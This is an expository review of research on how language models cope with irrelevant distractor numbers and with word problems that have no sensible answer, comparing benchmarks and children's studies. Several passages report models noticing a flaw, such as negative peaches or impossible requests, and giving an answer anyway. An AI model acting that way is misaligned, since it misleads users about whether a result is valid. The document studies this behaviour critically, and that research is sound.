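Each GSM-DC problem starts as a graph. The nodes are quantities, and an arrow between two nodes shows that one quantity depends on the other. The solution is a path through this graph. In one published example, the path runs through three quantities:

- Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets.
- Science Park has 1 more Zion market than Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets.
- Arts Campus has 4 times as many meat markets as Science Park has Zion markets.

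The problem is to find the number of meat markets. Distractors are nodes off the path. One sets the number of T&T supermarkets on Engineering Campus to four, and another sets the number of seafood supermarkets to the sum of the three quantities on the path. Distractors can depend on quantities on the path, but they don't change the answer because nothing on the path depends on them. The program then turns each node into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

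These sentences are unambiguous because the problem states exactly how to get each quantity, but people don't write this way. The original question, for example, is "How many Meat Market does Arts Campus have?"

GSM-DC also does its arithmetic modulo 5, so the solver divides every result by 5 and keeps only the remainder. Science Park has 4 Zion markets, 4 × 4 is 16, and 16 leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is 1. This prevents large numbers from causing errors, but it gives the models an unfamiliar rule. They must also define every quantity in a fixed format, which five worked examples show.

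A program gives each solution three scores. One is for the final answer. Path accuracy requires the solution to include every quantity it needs and no others, whatever operations it uses. Step accuracy requires every calculation to be correct as well. Four possible solutions to the market problem would score as follows:

| Solution | Path | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 3 + 1 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 1 | Right | Right | Right |
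| 3, then 3 + 1 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 2 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 (from Engineering Campus), then 4 + 1 = 0, then 4 × 0 = 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The correct solution, plus the number of seafood supermarkets | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The path score distinguishes miscalculating with the right quantities, as in 4 × 4 = 2, from calculating correctly with a wrong quantity, as when a solver starts from Engineering Campus.

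It covers only part of formulation, though. A solver who adds 4 to the number of Zion markets instead of multiplying has set up the calculation wrongly but still gets the path right. The scoring also penalizes a solver who calculates the number of seafood supermarkets and then ignores it, even though that solver was never confused about the answer.

### From one distractor to fifteen

Yang and colleagues tested six models, including xAI's Grok-3-Beta and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 100 problems for each combination of solution length and number of distractors. All six did worse with more distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43 percent with one distractor to 19 percent with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 percent.

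Both models lost 24 points, but Grok-3-Beta lost 56 percent of its correct solutions and GPT-4.1 lost 92 percent. If each of the 14 additional distractors spoiled the same share of the solutions that were still correct, that share would be about 6 percent for Grok-3-Beta (0.943¹⁴ ≈ 0.44) and 17 percent for GPT-4.1 (0.833¹⁴ ≈ 0.08). The second figure is very rough because GPT-4.1 had only two correct solutions at the end.

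The starting scores are surprisingly low, given that GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.1, solved about 95 percent of the ordinary problems in the GSM-Symbolic study. The modular arithmetic and strict scoring probably account for much of the difference. Final-answer accuracy also fell as distractors increased. It stayed relatively high, but random guessing among the five possible answers would be right 20 percent of the time.

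The researchers describe the rise in errors with a power law, where m is the number of distractors:

error rate with m distractors = error rate with one distractor × m^δ

They report that Grok-3-Beta's exponent δ grows from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step problems, and conclude that distractors do more harm when the solution is longer. The step accuracies they give for five-step problems don't fit this. Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose from 57 to 81 percent, so

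δ = ln(0.81 / 0.57) / ln 15 ≈ 0.13

With an exponent of 0.49, an error rate of 57 percent with one distractor would rise to an impossible 215 percent with fifteen. The researchers don't explain how they fitted the exponent. They may have used a different score, such as errors in the final answer. An exponent of 0.49 is possible if the error rate starts below about 27 percent, and final-answer errors could be that rare. Without an explanation of the fit, the exponent is poor evidence that longer problems make models more distractible.

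Even a correctly fitted exponent could mislead, because an error rate that starts high has little room to grow. GPT-4.1's error rate starts at 74 percent, so its exponent would be about 0.10, lower than Grok-3-Beta's, although GPT-4.1 lost a much larger share of its correct solutions.

The best evidence on where the errors arise comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model the researchers trained on GSM-DC problems without distractors. On new problems of 2 to 15 steps, it got every step right 82.0 percent of the time without distractors and 35.9 percent with them. Its path accuracy with distractors was 41.3 percent. Without them, it must have been at least 82.0 percent, because a solution with every step right also has the right path. So at least 40.7 of the 46.1 points it lost came from choosing the wrong quantities.

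Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors disrupt arithmetic as well. When this model chose the right path in a problem with distractors, it still made an error in 13 percent of its solutions, compared with 2 percent for a model trained on distractors. But this compares two differently trained models on the same problems, so it doesn't show that distractors made either model calculate less accurately. Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that arithmetic may be the main reason for lower scores on altered problems is clearly wrong for this model, at least with numbers this small.

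### Which distractors do most harm

*DAGGER*, the January 2026 study of problems in Bangla, compares three kinds of distractor. It adds them to Bangla versions of GSM8K and SVAMP problems, making 3,685 altered problems. The examples in the table apply each kind to the problem about Weng's babysitting. The error rates range from that of the most accurate model tested to that of the least accurate.

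| Kind of distractor | Example | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of a related entity | Weng's cousin earns $15 an hour | 46–94% |
| Another attribute | The house is 3 miles from Weng's home | 24–81% |
| Event with no effect | Weng offered to stay another 30 minutes, but the parents said no | 27–86% |

These rates include problems that the models would have got wrong anyway. The three lowest rates are probably those of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, because they average 32 percent, which matches its overall error rate on the altered problems. If so, other attributes and events without effect each added less than 10 points to its error rate on the plain problems, which was about 17 percent, and related entities added almost 30.

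This fits the GSM-IC result that a sentence about the problem's topic does more harm than one about shoe sizes. But a related entity is also the most likely of the three to make the problem ambiguous. If the question is how many apples there are and the new sentence gives the number a neighbour has, a reader might include those. Only one person checked the Bangla problems, so ambiguity could explain some of the difference.

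Events with no effect are a better test of comprehension. In the example, a solver who treats "another 30 minutes" as a signal to add will work out pay for 80 minutes, while one who pictures the evening will know that Weng went home after 50. The clause in the previous section about the kiwis Oliver nearly threw away works the same way.

Numbers that are almost unrelated to the question can still cause errors. *Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) adds numbers that have different units from the original ones and describe something else. In one problem, Dave can carry 9 trays at a time and has to collect 17 from one table and 55 from another, which takes 8 trips. The added text gives the distance Dave covered and the time it took. Nine models tested on the collection, called PROBLEMATHIC, scored between 16 and 42 percent lower on problems with added text than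 on the originals. The drop was smallest for Gemini-1.5 Pro and largest for Qwen-1.5 72B.

Contrary to the GSM-DC claim about longer solutions, the models' accuracy fell more on one-step problems than on problems with several steps, by an average of 27 percent against 16. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers built the test. Most of the published one-step scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 80 plain problems and 61 altered ones, which suggests that the two sets were those sizes. If so, they don't match problem for problem, and one may have been harder to begin with.

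The researchers also added distractors to GSM8K. They report accuracy drops of about 2 to 6 percent, but in their own table the accuracy of the model Yi 34B with one worked example fell from 54.3 to 38.3 percent. The abstract of the 2025 workshop version gives a maximum drop of 24 percent.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

A reasoning model has more opportunity both to notice that a number is irrelevant and to find a use for it. The table compares two models from *DAGGER*. Gemma 3 12B wrote an ordinary chain of thought, and Qwen3-8B could reason at length.

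| Model | Problems | Plain score | With distractors | Tokens, plain | Tokens, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | From GSM8K | 76.8% | 54.3% | 582 | 659 |
| Gemma 3 12B | From SVAMP | 72.3% | 48.7% | 518 | 612 |
| Qwen3-8B | From GSM8K | 88.0% | 70.5% | 2,074 | 3,662 |
| Qwen3-8B | From SVAMP | 81.1% | 66.9% | 1,802 | 3,534 |

Qwen3-8B kept about 81 percent of its plain score and Gemma about 69 percent. The two reasoning models in the study, Qwen3-8B and a 4-billion-parameter version, lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as the standard models. The comparison favours reasoning, but the models also differ in other ways. The researchers also capped the output at 7,168 tokens. Qwen3-8B used more than 3,500 on average, so it may have run out of space on some problems.

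The distractors nearly doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's solutions. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) argue that such extra reasoning can do harm. They gave reasoning models a question together with a random document, a random chat, or a passage generated to resemble the question. The table shows four models' scores on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Similar passage |
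|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |

The 2025 competition had only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the two strongest models lost the equivalent of one or two problems. DeepSeek-R1's score fell 35 points with the similar passages, a drop far too large to explain by chance on a few problems.

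The paper's abstract reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. That figure is for an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on eleven tests, most of them not mathematical. The average is a harmonic mean, which gives low scores a very large weight, so much of the drop comes from one test of tool use, on which the model fell from 10.2 to 0.8 percent. With an ordinary average, the model's score would fall from about 48 to 27 percent, a loss of 45 percent.

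When a distractor resembled the question more closely, models wrote more and got fewer answers right. Lee and colleagues infer that additional reasoning often reduces accuracy when distractors are present. But a passage that is hard to dismiss could cause both the extra reasoning and the errors. People also spend longer on problems they end up getting wrong, which doesn't show that they would do better by thinking less. A better test would give the same model the same problems with different limits on its reasoning.

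A long chain can also be a sign of recovery. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted disruptions into models' reasoning as they solved problems. The models usually recovered, though irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the chain more than three times as long. Expressions of doubt seemed to help. When the researchers paraphrased the chain to contain less doubt, it became shorter and the models became less accurate.

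Extra reasoning may still be an inefficient remedy. In *GSM-∞*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generated problems of increasing length and complexity and found that exponential increases in computation brought only linear gains. If doubling the computation adds 5 points, for example, the next 5 points require doubling it again.

A November 2026 benchmark seems to show that reasoning makes little difference to how well models handle distractors. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 openly available models a chain of four rules, such as "if A then B", among up to 128 irrelevant rules about other symbols. Accuracy never fell below 95 percent for five of the nine reasoning models and four of the seven models trained to answer directly. The lowest score was 65 percent, from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 given 64 irrelevant rules.

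However, the correct answer in this part of the test was always "True", so a model that gave that answer every time would score 100 percent. The models that answered directly may have done this. When the researchers added a contradiction and changed the correct answer to "Indeterminate", these models scored almost zero and usually still answered "True". Their high scores are therefore weak evidence that they had found the relevant rules. Small differences between the other models are also unreliable, because there were only 20 problems for each number of irrelevant rules.

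### Training on distractors

If models use irrelevant numbers because their training problems contained few of them, training on distractors should help. The GSM-DC study trained five copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems each, varying the number of distractors. For two-step problems, "few" means up to two distractors and "many" means at least five. The table shows step accuracy on new problems. The training problems had 2 to 15 steps, and the last two columns cover problems with more steps than that.

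| Distractors in training | 2–15 steps, plain | 2–15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, plain | 16–22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Mixture | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.6% | 15.3% |

Training with many distractors almost removed the drop on problems of familiar length, without making the model worse on plain ones. Training with few distractors also reduced that drop, but made the model worse on plain problems and on longer ones. There is no obvious reason why a few distractors would do more harm than many, and the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs.

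The distractors in the longer problems come from the same templates as those in training, although Yang and colleagues call these problems "out-of-distribution". The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to ignore one kind of distractor, but it doesn't test whether that model would ignore other kinds, such as the size of some kiwis or last year's prices.

PROBLEMATHIC goes slightly further, because GPT-4 helped produce the training distractors and people wrote the test distractors, but both sets followed the same rules about units and relevance. *Cutting Through the Noise* compares two versions of each of three small models, one trained on plain problems and the other on altered ones. Training on altered problems raised scores on problems with distractors by about 7 points on average, for both one-step and longer problems.

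Some of this gain had little to do with ignoring distractors. Llama-2 13B improved from 19.3 to 29.4 percent on longer problems with distractors, but also from 20.4 to 28.7 percent on longer problems without them. The solutions in the altered training set named the relevant quantities before calculating, which may help on any problem. Mixing plain and altered problems in training removed most of the average benefit, which would be surprising if the models had learned a general rule about relevance.

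*DAGGER* got better results without adding distractors to the training problems. Its models write a graph of the quantities in a problem and mark each as relevant or irrelevant, and a program then does the calculations. Gemma 3 12B lost 23 or 24 points to distractors when it wrote an ordinary chain of thought, but 12 to 14 after training on this format. It also lost about 13 points when it used the format without that training, so the smaller drop seems to come from the format. Training raised its scores both with and without distractors.

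The marks themselves also help. On SVAMP problems with distractors, models trained with the marks scored 65.4 percent, and models trained without them scored 60.4 percent. On plain problems, they scored almost the same, 76.8 and 76.2 percent. Deciding explicitly whether each number matters apparently makes a model less likely to use the wrong one. Weston and Sukhbaatar found a similar effect when they had a model rewrite the problem first.

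Zhang and colleagues tested a similar step on GSM-Noise, whose problems imitate the untidy way real users write. Asking models to clean up a problem before solving it improved performance by 2 to 12 percent. Training them to do so improved it by 4 to 13 percent with worked examples, and by 3 to 25 percent with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

The kind of training matters in *Lost in the Noise* too. With random documents added, Qwen3-4B solved 18.7 percent of the AIME problems before training. Training on worked examples with distractors lowered this to 11.3 percent, while reinforcement learning on the same data raised it to 27.7 percent. Adding a reward for identifying the useful information raised it to 28.8 percent. The training data and the test came from different sources, so some of the improvement carried over to new problems, although the kinds of distractor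 were the same. Some of the improvement may also come from getting better at mathematics rather than at ignoring distractors.

### The strongest models of 2026

Stronger models do better, but the results mostly concern a single distractor. In the March 2026 tests for *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most 2 points when given clauses that had passed the audit. Zhang and colleagues also found that closed models, whose weights are not public, handled untidy problems better than the open Llama and Qwen models.

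The steep declines on GSM-DC come from models of early 2025 or before, and companies have released stronger ones since, so the results are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would handle fifteen distractors. The November 2026 logic benchmark is more recent, but it included only open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Testing the best models on GSM-DC would be easy, because its program can generate new problems that no model has seen in training.

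## Problems that need real-world sense or have no answer

Problematic problems test whether a solver notices that the numbers in the text don't determine an answer, or that the obvious calculation doesn't fit the situation. This is a different skill from ignoring the irrelevant numbers in distractor clauses. Researchers gave problematic problems to children decades before anyone gave them to language models.

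### The captain and the planks

Around 1980, a team at a mathematics teaching institute in Grenoble believed that children check whether the data in a problem suit the question. One member tested this by asking 97 pupils in CE1 and CE2, the French second and third grades, how old a boat's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. The team reported in *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980) that 76 pupils (78 percent) calculated an age from the two numbers.

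The team then wrote six similar problems and asked pupils what they thought of them. By the team's count, 127 of 171 second- and third-graders took the problems seriously, compared with 23 of 118 fourth- and fifth-graders. Some pupils had doubts but answered anyway. One wrote that the captain was 26 and that the problem was fine, but that sheep seemed to have nothing to do with a captain.

Other pupils used what they knew about the world to pick a calculation. One pupil, asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs, rejected 130 and 120 as too high and settled on 125 ÷ 5 = 25. The pupil checked the results against how old shepherds can be, so this wasn't pure direct translation. In another case, an adult told a child only about 10 red pencils in one pocket, then asked how old the child was. The child answered 20. When the adult objected that this was plainly untrue, the child replied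 that the adult had given the wrong numbers.

The planks problem is less obviously odd. Steve buys four planks, each 2.5 m long. How many one-metre planks can he saw from them? Direct translation gives

4 × 2.5 = 10

But each plank yields only two whole metres, with half a metre left over, so the answer is

4 × 2 = 8

If Steve had four 2.5-litre containers of water instead, he could fill ten one-litre bottles. The numbers are the same in both stories, so the solver has to know that water, unlike planks, can be recombined.

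In 1994, Lieven Verschaffel, Erik De Corte and Sabien Lasure gave 75 Flemish fifth-graders ten problems of this kind, each paired with a standard problem. De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer report in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World* that only 17 percent of the pupils' reactions to the ten problems were realistic. That figure includes cases where a pupil gave the unrealistic answer but wrote a realistic comment beside it. Researchers in Japan, Venezuela and several European countries found the same tendency.

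### Why pupils answer anyway

The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld called this behaviour the suspension of sense-making. The usual explanation is that pupils have learned that every school problem has a solution, that the solution is one number, and that you get it by calculating with the numbers in the text, nearly always all of them. Hersant and Thomas (2025), in *Quelques conditions pour un bon départ en résolution de problèmes*, trace such rules to the "didactic contract", meaning what pupils imagine the teacher expects of them. A 13-year-old in one interview study said she knew about the real-world complications but would never think of including them, because "math isn't about things like that".

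The best evidence for this explanation comes from a 1997 study, described by De Corte and colleagues, that compared a written problem with a practical task. On a written test, children had to work out how many buses 328 people need if each bus holds 40. Since 328 ÷ 40 = 8.2, the answer is 9 buses, but only 2 of 20 children gave a realistic answer. When children had to order minivans for a party by telephone, 16 of 20 gave an appropriate answer. The two tasks differed in more than their realism, but the children could evidently work out what to do with leftover passengers. By contrast, warning pupils that some problems might be unsolvable had at best weak effects.

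De Corte and colleagues attribute pupils' unrealistic answers more to a strategy that works in school than to a cognitive deficit. They admit there is little direct evidence that pupils hold these rules. But when 332 student teachers marked pupils' answers to problematic problems, they accepted 56 percent of the unrealistic answers as correct and only 47 percent of the realistic ones, so an unrealistic answer such as "10 planks" may well get the better mark.

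### Five models and 287 problems

Strohmaier and colleagues gave these classic problems to five OpenAI models in 2025, along with problems from GSM8K, SVAMP and mathematics education research. Each model attempted all 287 problems five times, and the first author coded the 7,175 answers by hand. A second person coded 8 percent of them, and agreement between the two coders was high (kappa = 0.84).

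The researchers sorted the 287 problems into four types. There were 213 standard problems. Another 27 were "contextual", like the planks problem, and a model got credit only if it took the real-world complication into account. Another 20 were "weird", with an unrealistic setting but a calculation that worked, as in one about 27 unicorns, and calculating was acceptable. The last 27 were "nonsensical", like the captain's age, and the model had to decline to answer, repair the problem or state an assumption. Remarking that something was odd and then calculating anyway didn't count.

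The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers.

| Model | Classic problematic problems | Mathematics education | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.9 | 84.6 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.8 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
| o3 | 79.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 92.4 |

The reasoning model o3 solved every standard problem in all five attempts. It also handled 85 percent of its attempts at contextual problems realistically, compared with 47 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. In one contextual problem, a man wants to stretch a rope between two poles 12 m apart but has only pieces 1.5 m long. Dividing gives 8 pieces, but he needs more because the knots use up rope. The only correct answer came from one of GPT-5's attempts.

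On the nonsensical problems, o3 calculated an answer in 29 percent of its attempts and remarked on the difficulty but still calculated in another 16 percent, about 61 of 135 attempts in total. By the scores in the table, 42 of o3's 500 answers on SVAMP were unacceptable. None of these can be answers to standard problems, and a weird problem counts against a model only if the model gets the answer wrong. Most of the 42 therefore probably came from SVAMP's nine nonsensical problems, which o3 attempted 45 times. That would leave only about 20 failures in 90 attempts at the captain's age and the other classic nonsensical problems.

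This matters because SVAMP's nonsensical problems are accidental. Their writers had an answer in mind, and a solver who guesses it may be giving users what they want. The better results on the classic problems are also ambiguous, since o3 may have recognised them. The captain's age problem is famous enough that its use in a Chinese school exam made the news. Wendy Wu of the *South China Morning Post* reported that one pupil there put the captain's age at 18 or over, because minors can't legally operate a vessel. Another answered 36, reasoning that a narcissistic captain would match the number of animals to his age, so even that answer doesn't prove that a solver missed the absurdity.

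### Do the models make sense of the problems?

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models "don't make sense of word problems" and have instead perfected direct translation. They base this conclusion partly on these results and partly on how language models produce text.

The results alone don't support such a strong conclusion. If models considered the context only when they couldn't solve a problem without it, as the researchers suggest, o3 should have answered 10 to the planks problem and made the corresponding mistake on most other contextual problems, but it avoided such mistakes 85 percent of the time. Flemish fifth-graders reacted realistically 17 percent of the time under more lenient scoring, while o3 and GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to about 80 percent of a set that included problems from the same study. The models' results therefore can't show that models are unable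 to make sense of a situation unless the children's lower rate shows the same about children.

The models could still have scored well by recalling the classic problems, which have been in print for decades. To guard against recall on the 20 problems taken from PISA, the international school tests, the researchers wrote new versions with the same mathematics in a different setting, and o3 solved those too. But the PISA problems were ordinary test problems, so new versions of the planks and rope problems would be a much better test of whether the models had worked out the complication for themselves.

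A weaker argument is that models don't build a situation model because they predict one token at a time. The researchers write that in pure token-by-token generation "there is no hidden layer to analyze", but activation patching in hidden layers has shown that some models choose an operation before calculating with it.

More recent work has also found internal signs of missing information. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell answerable from unanswerable mathematics problems using only a model's hidden state just before it began to answer. They tested this on six openly available models with a different collection of problems. The probe ranked a random unanswerable problem above a random answerable one between 77% and 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words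 in the problem did far worse, so the probe wasn't relying on vocabulary alone. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) found a similar signal for impossible mathematics and coding questions in 11 models, which often answered the questions anyway.

To produce a signal that a quantity is missing, a model has to relate what the question needs to what the text provides. This is part of what a situation model does, though it is much less than picturing Steve sawing planks. Predicting text token by token evidently doesn't prevent a model from doing it.

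### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

If a model can recognise that a problem has no answer, the wording of the prompt may help explain why it gives one anyway. Strohmaier and colleagues began every request with the sentence "You're solving a mathematical word problem", to imitate how a student might use a chatbot. This puts the model in a similar position to a pupil in a mathematics lesson, who has reason to think that the teacher wants a number. On the pragmatic account of distractor errors, a solver in that position could notice the flaw and still give an answer. GPT-4.1 did this when its calculation gave Jill −3 peaches, which it called "unusual, but let's continue as per the math". The researchers didn't test the models without the opening sentence, so it isn't clear how many of the failures it caused.

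In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) varied how models could respond. They tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable version and a version made impossible by changing one detail. In one pair, the left end of a loaded beam must lift 3.49 mm off its support, but the impossible version gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

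GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Three other recent Claude models failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 replies, but all 12 mentioned the flaw. In 11 of those, the model solved a corrected version of the problem and reported it as "solved". Yang and Wang count these replies as failures, whereas Strohmaier's team would probably have accepted most of them as repairs, so the two studies' failure rates measure different things.

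Yang and Wang then replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 9 of the 30 impossible problems to rejecting all of them, and Opus 5 went from 12 to 30. In most of its earlier misses, Opus 4.8 hadn't mentioned the flaw, so the new format may have prompted it to check for flaws as well as report them. However, it also solved fewer of the valid problems, 19 instead of 24. Opus 5's baseline was unstable, since it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in earlier runs with the original format. Even so, changing the reply format helped some of these models much more than warnings helped schoolchildren.

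Models have scored lower on everyday requests. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that contain many numbers but assume something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time, and models did worse when a request contained more numbers. The researchers kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed, so these scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

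In many cases a model identified the impossibility but carried out the request anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact without the task. The models got over 90 percent right. Since they had already identified the problem, this mainly confirms that they had the knowledge and didn't act on it, like the 13-year-old who kept real-world facts out of her sums.

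*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a social media post that asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Four chatbots advised walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) found the same preference in six of seven models when the distance was 100 metres. Hiding or changing the distance moved every model towards driving, so the number had a strong influence, much as a keyword does in direct translation. But the models were less inclined to recommend walking to the car wash than to a coffee shop at the same distance, so the need to bring the car had some effect, though not enough to make most of them recommend driving.

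A single question like this is a poor test of a model's understanding because the result depends heavily on the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when its only instructions were to reason in a set structure. When longer instructions included the same structure, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one version of those instructions and in 6 of 20 with another.

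### Practice on solvable problems

Pupils may learn from years of solvable problems to expect problems to have an answer, and models might learn the same from their training. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. They scored replies to 274 problems, each with a missing or conflicting fact. Replies earned the most points for asking for the fact, fewer for giving an answer with the fact left as a variable, and fewer still for declining to answer. They lost points for making up a value. After training only on solvable problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.7 to 93.9 percent, but its score on the flawed problems fell from 22.8 to 8.7. When about 30 percent of the training problems lacked a necessary fact, that score reached 51.7, and GSM8K accuracy was still 91.5 percent.

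The parallel with pupils is incomplete. The same training on solvable problems slightly raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.3 to 6.2. A separate measure, how often Qwen3-8B declined to answer another set of unanswerable word problems, hardly changed, going from 72.6 to 74.1 percent. Some of Qwen's lower score may therefore reflect less helpful replies rather than a failure to notice that something was missing.

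Familiarity with a particular problem may also make a model less likely to notice a contradiction in it. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) planted contradictions in 177 olympiad problems that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had already solved twice. The model detected 23 percent of the contradictions in the fifth of the problems whose wording it found most predictable, and 34 percent in the middle fifth. Surface matching would produce this pattern, because a model that recognises a problem can reproduce the usual solution without checking whether the details still fit. The overall correlation was modest, at 0.26, and the model hit its length limit in more than a third of its attempts at these problems, so it may have run out of space before reporting some contradictions.
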